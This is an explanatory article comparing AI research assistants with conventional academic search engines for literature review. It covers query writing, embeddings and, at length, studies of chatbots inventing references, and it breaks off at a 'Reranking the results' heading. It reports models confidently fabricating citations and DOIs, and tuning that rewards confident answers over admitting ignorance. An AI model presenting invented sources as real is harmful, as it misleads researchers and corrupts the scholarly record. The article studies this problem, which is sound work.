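# How AI assistants changed literature review between 2022 and 2025, compared with conventional search engines

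## Literature searching before 2022 and the AI tools that followed

A literature review is a survey of what researchers have published on a question. It can be two pages of background at the front of a thesis, or a report of several hundred pages that a health agency uses to decide which drugs to pay for. Either way, the reader should learn what earlier studies found, where they disagree and what nobody has examined yet.

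A literature review has five steps. The reviewer searches for papers, then screens out irrelevant ones, usually by title and abstract first and then by full text. The third step is reading and extraction, in which the reviewer records each remaining paper's method, number of participants and result. The reviewer then synthesises the findings by combining them into one account (in medicine, often one pooled statistical estimate), and cites the paper that supports each claim. In a systematic review, the reviewer follows a written protocol for all five steps and tries to find every study that meets criteria stated in advance. An ordinary background review has no protocol, and the reviewer stops when the state of the research seems clear.

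Before 2022, computers did much of the searching but little of the other work in a literature review. Programs such as Abstrackr could rank papers likely to be relevant higher in the screening list, but people still did most of the screening (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, 2026). From late 2022, software built on language models began to take on all five steps. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can answer questions and write.

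### How a database search worked

The main search systems were already old by 2022. PubMed, the free index of biomedical papers, dates from 1996, and Google Scholar and Scopus (Elsevier's subscription database) both date from 2004 (Tay, 2024, *Mega databases, AI and semantic searches*). Web of Science is another subscription index. Aaron Tay is a librarian at Singapore Management University who has tested most of the products below.

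Careful searchers of PubMed, Scopus or Web of Science wrote Boolean queries, which join search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Adamidi and colleagues used a query with the usual structure for their survey. One group of terms describes the technology ("large language model", LLM and agentic), and a second group has thirteen phrases for the task, from "academic search" to "literature screening". OR joins the terms within each group, and AND joins the two groups, so the query returns only records that contain at least one term from each. In May 2026 it returned 1,589 records, of which 34 remained after screening.

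The matching is literal. That query could miss a paper on "using GPT-4 to find trials" because its wording matches neither group. The traditional remedy is a controlled list of subject headings. PubMed's list is called MeSH. The US National Library of Medicine assigns these headings to articles regardless of their wording, so a search on the heading "Myocardial Infarction" also finds papers that use only the term "heart attack". A thorough medical search combines the headings with free-text synonyms and can include dozens of terms.

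This work gives the searcher an exact set of records and a count of them. Anyone who runs the same query on the same database gets the same records, plus any added since, so a review can publish its query for others to check.

In Google Scholar, by contrast, the user types a few words and receives a ranked list, and Google does not publish the ranking method. Gusenbauer and Haddaway (2020), in *What every researcher should know about searching*, call it by far the most common search tool among researchers and think it very good for finding a particular article. They rate it poorly for systematic searching, and could recommend only half of the 28 systems they had tested as stand-alone tools for that purpose.

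The systems also differ in what they index. Many databases hold only titles, abstracts and keywords, as Gusenbauer and Haddaway point out, so their searches miss terms that occur only in the body of a paper. Google Scholar indexes full text from almost every major publisher. This helps a researcher who wants every paper that used a certain laboratory kit, which an abstract seldom mentions, but a search for a common term also returns every paper that mentions it in passing.

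Google Scholar also gives searchers few ways to reduce that noise. According to Tay's *Scholar Labs Early Review* (November 2025), it lacks nested Boolean groups, subject headings, bulk export and a way to search only titles and abstracts. Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results for any query. For years it also limited queries to 256 characters, which Google has since raised to 2,048. Tay cites a 1,391-character search from Cochrane, the organisation best known for systematic reviews in medicine. Much of the search consisted of drug names joined by OR, and researchers who wanted to run it in Google Scholar had to simplify it, probably losing relevant papers.

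Reviewers can also find papers without a query. They start from a good paper, check its reference list and the later papers that cite it, then do the same for each relevant paper they find. Librarians call this snowballing. It finds papers that use terms the reviewer wouldn't have thought to search for, but it can miss a group of studies that researchers connected to the starting paper don't cite.

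### Recall, precision and number needed to read

Three measures describe how good a search is:

- Recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers that exist
- Precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers returned
- Number needed to read = 1 ÷ precision

Medical papers call recall "sensitivity". In an invented example, 50 papers exist on whether night shifts raise nurses' blood pressure. A broad query returns 2,000 records, 48 of them relevant. Its recall is 48 ÷ 50, or 96%, and its precision is 48 ÷ 2,000, or 2.4%, so the reviewer reads about 42 records for each relevant one. A narrow query returns 60 records, 30 of them relevant. Its recall is lower, at 60%, but its precision is 50%, so the reviewer reads only two records for each relevant one.

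For a student who needs a page of background, the narrow query is clearly better. Thirty papers are enough to learn the main views in the field, and they take a day or two to read. For a systematic review, the narrow query could seriously distort the result. Suppose the 20 missing papers are mostly small studies that found no effect and used unusual terms. A pooled estimate from the other 30 would then overstate the danger of night shifts, and readers of the finished review would have no way to tell. Systematic reviewers read many irrelevant records to avoid this. Adamidi and colleagues kept 34 papers out of 1,589 records, or about one in every 47.

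Gusenbauer and Haddaway sort searches into three types by purpose. A lookup search is for finding a known item or fact, and it ends with the first result that fits. An exploratory search is for learning a subject, and its goal shifts as the searcher learns. A systematic search is meant to find everything, using a method that others can repeat. They insist that a systematic search should follow an exploratory one, because reviewers cannot write the query until they know the field's vocabulary.

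Recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, is hard to measure because nobody can count all the relevant papers that exist. Testers therefore treat the studies in a finished systematic review as the complete set and check how many of them a search finds. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews* says that Canada's Drug Agency used a similar method with seven of its completed projects to compare its usual searches with three newer tools. The agency reported recall, number needed to read and the time each search took.

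Gehanno, Rollin and Darmoni (2013), in *Is the coverage of google scholar enough to be used alone*, looked up the 738 studies behind 29 systematic reviews in Google Scholar and found all of them. This result measures coverage, which is only an upper limit on recall. Boeker, Vach and Motschall (2013), in *Google Scholar as replacement for systematic literature searches*, objected that such tests only confirm that known references are in the index, whereas a reviewer has to find them with a query.

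In one study that Tay cites, Google Scholar held 97.2% of the relevant papers, but a realistic query retrieved 72.6% of them, and only 46.4% were within the 1,000 results that a user can view. A second study reached a recall of 92.9%, but its precision was 0.13%, which means reading about 770 records for each relevant one.

### Four kinds of AI tool

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, a figure repeated in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025). The first version of ChatGPT could not search any database. It generated its answers from patterns learned in training, including any references a user asked for. Adamidi and colleagues remark that one test of ChatGPT and Google's Bard involved no genuine retrieval, since neither chatbot queried anything.

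AI research assistants began to spread in 2023. Products such as Elicit, Consensus, Undermind and later Ai2 Asta combine a language model with a database of papers. They use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that they first find papers close in meaning to the question and then write an answer from them. They can access the titles and abstracts of most journal articles, but the full text of only a minority. Tay (2026), in *Lost in the AI Search Maze?*, notes that these products generally have fixed checks to ensure that every paper they cite exists, but that no such check can ensure that the paper is described correctly. Some products do much more than search. Elicit, for example, added a workflow for systematic reviews in early 2025 and can extract data from up to 500 papers, according to Shiri (2026) in *Beyond search*.

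Google added a Deep Research mode to its Gemini chatbot in December 2024, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. The user asks a question, and the model plans an investigation, runs many searches, adjusts them based on what it finds and writes a long report with citations. These modes search the open web, which gives them government reports, company documents and news that the paper databases mostly lack, along with web pages of every quality. Tay complained that Gemini Deep Research relied mainly on the general web and did not use Google Scholar or Google Books. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also apply the term "deep research" to Elicit, Consensus, Undermind and Asta, which now search in several rounds too, but within databases of papers.

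Coding agents, built for programmers, arrived in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in the spring. A coding agent runs commands and reads files on the user's own computer, so it can reach whatever the computer can, including a folder of PDFs, the open web, or a scholarly database that programs can connect to. Tay's *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* (July 2026) describes instructions that make Claude Code or Codex build a PubMed search much as a medical librarian would. The agent looks up MeSH headings, tries out terms, tests pilot queries and logs every decision, while ordinary program code enforces the steps it must not skip. Tay does not think it beats the best human experts. But it produces a Boolean query with an exact count of hits that anyone can run again, which was lost with search by meaning.

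Developers have since begun to package such instructions for researchers. In *Google Antigravity*, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026) announced two such packages on December 1, 2026 for Antigravity, Google's tool for running agents. One helps scientists curate datasets and the other helps them verify citations.

### What the products search

The various AI tools rely on rather few databases. The most important is Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million publications that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) launched in 2015. Shiri reports that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind draw on it. Ai2's own Asta, released in August 2025, does too. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and PubMed supply some of the other data.

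| Product | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex; papers that the user uploads |
| Consensus | Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex; full text from publishers with which it has agreements, among them Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis |
| Undermind | Semantic Scholar and other open sources; full text of open-access papers only |
| Ai2 Asta | Semantic Scholar: about 108 million abstracts and over 12 million open-access full texts |
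| Scopus AI | Scopus, a smaller and more selective index |
| Scholar Labs | Google Scholar |
| Gemini and ChatGPT deep research modes | The open web |

Asta has about one full-text paper for every nine abstracts, according to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa. If a researcher needs a detail from the methods section of an article in a subscription journal, Undermind and Asta will probably not find it, and Consensus will find it only if it has an agreement with that publisher. Access could also shrink, because Tay warns that publishers now have a strong commercial incentive to close off even abstracts. Nearly all the assistants cover books poorly, which matters most to historians and other scholars in the humanities.

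### Google Scholar and the databases add AI

Conventional search engines have changed too, so any comparison with AI assistants needs a date. In November 2024, Anurag Acharya, a founder of Google Scholar, expressed doubt in *Nature* that language models could summarise several papers accurately. On November 18, 2025, Google (2025) introduced Scholar Labs, which takes questions in ordinary language. Given a question about how caffeine affects short-term memory, it splits the question into parts, searches Google Scholar for all of them and returns a list of papers, with a note on how each relates to the question.

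The design is cautious and leaves readers to combine the papers themselves. When Tay tried the tool on its first day, it stopped after finding 50 relevant papers or examining 300 results, whichever came first, so it could miss a relevant paper far down the ranking, just as someone scrolling by hand could.

Scholar Labs was at first open to a limited number of users. By June 2026, Google Scholar was offering a faster version to everyone with an account. Two months later, it also added AI to the ordinary results page with the feature described in Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026). A link beside some results now opens a short summary of what the paper contributes on the user's question, its methods and its caveats. The link appears only for English papers that the user has the right to read.

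The subscription databases also adopted AI search. Web of Science launched Smart Search in April 2025, which Hayashi, in *AI Innovations in Academic Search*, describes as replacing Boolean syntax with plain-language questions. Scopus followed in August 2026 with two features that Tay (2026) examines in *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding*. One searches by meaning, and the other turns a question into a Boolean query, with AND between concepts and OR between synonyms, which the user can correct before running it. Tay advises distinguishing three operations that a database may combine and that can each fail independently: working out what the user meant, rewriting the question as a query, and matching by meaning. If the software misinterprets the question and sets the wrong filter, even a well-formed Boolean query will return irrelevant papers.

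## Why chatbots invent references, and how often

A chatbot without search writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats.

### How a model produces a reference

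Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer was a 2010 article by Chitturi and three co-authors, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It had a journal, a volume, an issue and page numbers, but no such article exists. Niimi traced several of its parts to different real publications, which suggests how the model put it together:

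1. The requested format starts with authors, so a surname is the likeliest opening. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real authors in the field.
2. A year follows the names, and the model picks one that suits the subject.
3. The title opens with "RFM and CLV", as a real paper's title does, and continues with words common in marketing titles.
4. The journal is real and publishes this kind of work.
5. Volume, issue and page numbers complete the format, and the model fills them with ordinary values.

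A chatbot writes each part of a reference to fit the parts before it, and doesn't check the finished reference against a database. A reader who knows the field therefore sees familiar names, a familiar journal and the right layout, even when the paper doesn't exist. Invented references can pass as real, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them.

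A model guesses a DOI, the registered code that links to an article's page, in the same way. DOIs start with a publisher's prefix, and many publishers number their articles in sequence, so a guessed code can easily belong to another article.

Asking a chatbot for references prompts it to invent them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put questions to ten models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained one. When a user does ask, the model's training pushes it to answer. Developers tune chatbots on human ratings, which according to Niimi penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed replies.

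A chatbot picks each token partly at random, so the references it invents differ from one run to the next, while real ones tend to recur. Naser sent each prompt to each model three times. References that a model gave at least twice matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave once. Agreement between models was an even better sign: 95.6% of the titles that three or more models produced were real, compared with 16.5% of those from a single model. Running a prompt several times is therefore an easy first filter, though it favours famous papers.

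### The first measurements

Later researchers usually compare their figures with those in Walters and Wilder (2023), *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The 84 reviews contained 636 references, which Walters and Wilder looked up in Google Scholar, PubMed, Scopus, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if they found a work with the same or nearly the same title and authors, even if the reference gave the wrong journal or year.

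GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Both did badly on chapters in edited books, with 70% invented, although the reviews cited only 33 chapters in all. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had errors serious enough to hinder a reader looking for the paper. Most of the errors were in numbers, such as the year, volume or pages. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and free of serious errors.

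Walters and Wilder calculated that 51% of the 732 references examined in six earlier, smaller studies were invented. The rates ranged from 17% in one medical study to 94% in a geography study with only 18 references.

Walters and Wilder doubted that word prediction alone could explain their results, because they expected pure prediction to get nearly every reference wrong. They suspected that ChatGPT also had a mechanism for recognising references and copying them exactly, which sometimes failed. Niimi's experiment supports the simpler explanation that prediction alone reproduces a reference exactly if it appeared often enough in the training text.

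### Why little-studied topics fare worse

A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, lecture notes and blog posts, so once the model has written the title and first author, one continuation is far more likely than any other, and the model repeats it correctly. An obscure paper may appear only a handful of times, which leaves many continuations about equally likely, and the model mixes in details from other papers.

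Niimi tested this with 100 references that GPT-4.1 generated on twenty computer science topics. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched nothing. For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi scored how close the text was to the true record, with 1 meaning identical, and fitted this line:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(number of citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.2. Accuracy started to climb steeply at around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model reproduced records almost word for word. These thresholds are rough, because half of the papers sampled had more than 818 citations, which left few obscure ones to measure.

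Accuracy also differs between the parts of a reference. Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, whereas co-authors and journals needed about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi thinks the model usually guesses the year from when research on the subject was most active. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested several models on 50 computer science topics. Every model was less accurate on authors than on the other four parts checked.

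Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, looked for the same effect within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write literature reviews, each with at least 20 references, on three mental disorders. Major depression has a very large literature, binge eating disorder a moderate one, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance) a small one. For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments.

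GPT-4o produced 176 references and invented 35 of them, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented far more of the references in the specialised review than in the general one (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder it invented more in the general review. With only one review for each combination of disorder and question, a single unusual output could account for that reversal. The gap between depression and the other two disorders rests on more references, so it is harder to dismiss.

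Thirty-three of the invented references had a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a reference exists, unless the reader also checks that the title on the page matches the one cited.

The pattern also appears between fields. In Naser's test, 26.6% of references in artificial intelligence had no confirmed match, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, whose papers are mostly in subscription journals. All ten models also did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers instead of foundational ones.

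Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models about papers that did not exist and about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the paper did not exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain nothing about a made-up paper but just enough about an obscure real one to encourage a guess.

### Newer models without search

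In November 2026, the Russian magazine TechInsider reported on a Stanford University study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references (Vladimir Gubailovsky, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, translated title).

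Tests with search switched off do not support this. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on March 10, 2026. They asked each model to list ten papers published since 2020 on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes and brain injuries, and explicitly told it not to invent any. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced them.

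Seifi and Seyfi found at least one error in 165 of 300 references (55.0%), and 85 (28.3%) did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. On blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a topic with several very large trials, the three models together invented 2 of 30 references. They invented 15 of 30 on multimodal brain monitoring, which has no large trials and whose terminology varies between hospitals. Seifi and Seyfi call the results by topic exploratory because each model gave only ten references per topic.

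*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of models, also without search. The share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half of the requests, so roughly a fifth of the references it gave were invented.

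Researchers are often better off when a chatbot refuses to give a reference than when it invents one, but a test that scores helpfulness may count the refusal as a failure. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, asked the three chatbots 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea, then asked which references they had used. Search was off, so they had not looked any up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the questions. The other two always gave some, but for individual questions up to half of ChatGPT-5.2's references and up to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were invented. Claude still received the lowest reliability scores, on a scale that includes transparency about sources.

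Newer models do not always invent fewer references. Naser found that the rate of invented references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

Asking a chatbot to check its own references does not reliably fix the problem either. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, tried this in the second half of 2025 with five free tools (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity). They gave each tool the abstracts of 40 articles from the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asked for ten related references per article, and then told it to confirm each reference's DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link.

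Even after that request, 47.8% of the 2,000 references were what Gao and colleagues call a complete miss, meaning that none of the identifiers or links was right and the reference was not in the original article's own list. The rate was 11.2% for Grok and 78.5% for Gemini. Gao and colleagues conclude that the extra request did not help, but they had no comparison group without it, so they could have missed a small benefit.

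### Newer models with search

A chatbot with search can copy a reference from a web page instead of composing it. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of search by giving the same models the same research questions with search off and on. They checked individual claims and counted a reference failure if the cited work did not exist or its details were wrong. With search, failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because only the search setting changed, this is stronger evidence of its effect than any comparison between separate studies.

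Some systems invent even fewer references. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents that research biomedical questions, checked 4,863 identifiers and found about 35 invented ones, or 0.7%. About 15% of GLM-5.1's identifiers did not exist, far more than for any other model in the test. Most of these were clinical trial numbers that the model had written from memory. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a comparison of nine AI models on surgical information, five models, including ChatGPT-5 Think and two versions of Perplexity, invented no references, while 34% of Grok 3's references were invented.

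Newer models have come close to solving the problem in the best systems with search, if "solving" it means only that the cited papers exist. But search does not guarantee that a chatbot will cite real papers. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) found that Bing's chatbot, which could search the web, scored as badly as ChatGPT 3.5, while the research assistants Elicit and SciSpace made almost no errors. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chatbot except the medical tool OpenEvidence returned some invented references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were invented and fewer than half were correct in every detail.

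Wrong details are now more common than invented references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. They asked each model, with search on, to produce the full reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The models got 83.6% of the details right and made up 1.8%. Most of the other errors were omissions. Only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

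Even with search, the models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. But memory cannot explain the whole drop. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so it could not have memorised papers from 2025 or 2026, yet its accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that difference to search engines having indexed fewer of the newest papers.

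In the best remedy they tested, the model wrote a reference, an ordinary program fetched the publisher's record, and the model then corrected its reference against that record. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

### Why the rates do not form one trend

The tests behind the headline figures differed too much to show whether OpenAI's models got worse between 2023, when GPT-4 invented 18% of its references, and 2026, when GPT-5.3 invented 27%. GPT-4 was writing about subjects like Stonehenge and could cite well-known books, whereas GPT-5.3 had to name recent papers in a medical subspecialty. The table shows the other differences.

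| Study | Model | Date | Search | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | April 2023 | Off | No work with a similar title and authors | 55%; 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | June 2025 | Not stated in the methods | No work with a similar title and authors | 19.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Five free tools | July to December 2025 | Not stated | No correct identifier or link, and not in the article's own list | 47.8% |
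| Uçar and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2; DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Off | No such publication found | 18.2–50.0%; 10.0–58.3% per question |
| Naser | Ten models | Published March 2026 | Off | Match with a real record scored below 80 out of 100 | 11.4–56.8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | March 2026 | Off | Not found in any of four sources | 28.3% |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation* | 26 models | Published September 2026 | Off | No such paper in an index | 10.2–98.4% |
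| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Thinking; Claude Opus 4.5 | Published February 2026 | Off, then on | Work does not exist or details are wrong, per claim | 28.1% to 6.4%; 38.6% to 7.0% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Several agents | Published June 2026 | On | Identifier leads to no record | 0.7% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Published July 2026 | Default settings | Invented reference | 7.1% |

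The definition of a hallucinated reference can more than double the reported rate. Naser scored every reference for its similarity to a real record and called anything below 80 a hallucination. Many references just under that threshold cited real papers but got details wrong. A second check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 were genuine. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the highest rate among the ten models from 56.8% to 23.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 45.3% to 16.7%.

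Other studies use different criteria. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a real paper as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year are wrong. Walters and Wilder would have counted a paper as real even with a slightly wrong title and the wrong year. Gao and colleagues counted a real, relevant paper as a complete miss if its identifiers and link were wrong and the original article had not cited it.

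Faulty checking can also count real references as invented. The first count of invented references in *OpenBioRQ* was more than ten times too high because the checking program had treated temporary database failures as missing papers.

The same model can therefore do well in one study and badly in another. Grok 4 invented none of its references in a study of surgical information, but half of them in a neurocritical care study that disabled search. Gemini 2.5 Flash also invented none in the surgical study, but it had the highest number of complete misses among the five tools that Gao and colleagues tested.

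## Searching by meaning: how an assistant finds papers

A chatbot that searches before it answers mostly cites papers that exist, but it may not find the right ones. Research assistants and deep research tools search using up to five techniques: writing database queries, comparing texts by meaning, reranking the results, following citations, and searching again after reading what they have found.

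The question of how many people die with an undiagnosed thyroid cancer can illustrate all five. Pathologists answer it by examining thyroid glands during autopsies. A meta-analysis pooled six decades of these studies, and two of the research teams below used it as an example.

### Writing the query

For that meta-analysis, a human searcher wrote a PubMed query with three groups of terms joined by AND: thyroid tumours, autopsy and prevalence. It returned 198 records, including 76.5% of the relevant studies. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 for a query on the same topic. One version of the model wrote three similar groups, then added a fourth that required the term "Meta-Analysis" or "Systematic Review". This query returned three records, none of them relevant. The reviewers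 needed original autopsy studies, and the fourth group excluded most of these.

The first large test of such queries came in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles of 72 systematic reviews of diagnostic tests from CLEF TAR, a standard test collection, and ran the queries it wrote on PubMed. Their prompts ranged from a one-sentence request to a description of an expert searcher's job plus a good query for another review as an example. The example made the biggest difference. ChatGPT's queries found up to 50% of the relevant papers with it and at most 13% without it, while the reviews' original queries found 83%.

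Using ChatGPT's queries from the best prompt, a reviewer would read about 13 records for each relevant one, compared with 48 using the original queries. Wang and colleagues therefore thought ChatGPT's queries might suit rapid reviews, in which researchers accept some missed studies to save time. They also found that 55% of the MeSH headings in these queries did not exist, because the model had made up plausible ones, as it does with references.

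The test favoured the original queries, because the reviewers had mostly judged records that those queries returned. Where ChatGPT did worst, more than 94% of the records it retrieved had not been judged, so some relevant ones may have counted against it.

Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with several models, but their best recall was only 15%, partly because 1,771 of their 11,200 queries had misplaced parentheses. The original study had discarded malformed queries and asked for new ones, but Staudinger and colleagues ran whatever the models wrote.

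Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) then repeated both studies in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*. A program rejected queries that broke the syntax rules or returned no records, and the model tried again, up to 20 times. GPT-3.5's recall went back up to 51%. The original team was defending its own result, so this is not independent confirmation, but it shows why a query written by a model needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

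| Study, all on CLEF TAR | Model | Recall of its queries | Recall of the original queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | 50% | 83% |
| Staudinger and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 15% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | 51% | 84% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 65% | 84% |

The 2025 study also tested a way to match the recall of human searchers. The model wrote one query from each of several papers already known to be relevant, and a program joined the queries with OR. On a second collection of 40 topics, GPT-3.5's combined queries found 74% of the relevant papers, compared with 72% for manual queries. But only about one in 5,000 of the records they retrieved was relevant, which makes the results impractical to screen by hand.

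All these models wrote queries without seeing what PubMed returned. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, used those results to train a small open model. The model wrote several queries for a published review, a program ran them on PubMed, and each query earned a reward based on how many of the review's studies it found. Leaving out a scaling factor and points for correct format, one version of the reward is:

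reward = recall + recall × log₁₀₁(1 + 100 × precision)

The formula multiplies the precision term by recall, so a precise query that misses most of the studies scores low. A query with 80% recall and 3% precision scores 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.04, while one with 20% recall and 50% precision scores 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.37.

After training on about 33,000 reviews, the model reached an average recall of 70% on 1,000 reviews published after its training data ended. Before training, it had reached 35% with the best prompt. OpenAI's much larger o3 reached 69% with no special training, and GPT-4o reached 44%. On CLEF TAR, the trained model came within 1% of the experts' recall while returning about one-seventeenth as many records. On the second collection, the experts' queries were better.

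Only 32% of the trained model's queries found more than 90% of the relevant studies, which the averages don't show. This is a problem for systematic reviewers because, when they start on a new topic, they can't tell whether a particular query is one of that 32%.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Tay points out in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that most databases put an implied AND between search words, so a search for "open access citation advantage" excludes any paper that never uses "advantage". Some search engines instead use BM25, a formula that scores each paper by how often the search terms occur in it and how rare those terms are overall. A paper with three of the four words stays in the results at a lower rank, but BM25 can't find a paper that uses none of them.

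Embeddings can. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text. A search system makes one for every paper in advance, usually from the title and abstract. When a user asks a question, the system makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the papers whose embeddings are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

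Here q is the question's list of numbers, d is the paper's, and |q| is the length of q, which is √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²). A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers. They stand roughly for thyroid tumours, examination after death, and patients' feelings.

| Text | Embedding | Words shared with the question | Similarity |
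|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "Undiagnosed thyroid cancer in people who died of other causes" | (3, 4, 0) | | |
| Paper A: "Occult papillary carcinoma at routine autopsy" | (4, 3, 0) | None | 0.96 |
| Paper B: "Anxiety among people awaiting thyroid cancer surgery" | (3, 0, 4) | People, thyroid, cancer | 0.36 |

All three lists have length 5. For paper A, the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, and 24 ÷ 25 is 0.96. For paper B, it is 3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4 = 9, and 9 ÷ 25 is 0.36. Ranking by embeddings therefore puts paper A first, although it shares no keyword with the question. A keyword search would put paper B first because it matches three words, even though it is about something else.

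Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has a neat label like "thyroid tumours". From large amounts of text, the model learns that "autopsy" and "post-mortem" turn up in similar contexts, so it gives them similar numbers.

This method has two drawbacks. Every paper in the index has some similarity to every question, so the results have no natural end, and the system stops at a set number of papers or a minimum score. The system also summarises each abstract as a single list of numbers, which can obscure the detail that decides whether a paper is relevant. Adamidi and colleagues describe SemRank, which aims to fix this second problem by using a language model to identify the specific scientific concepts in each paper and in the question, then matching them.

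### Reranking the results

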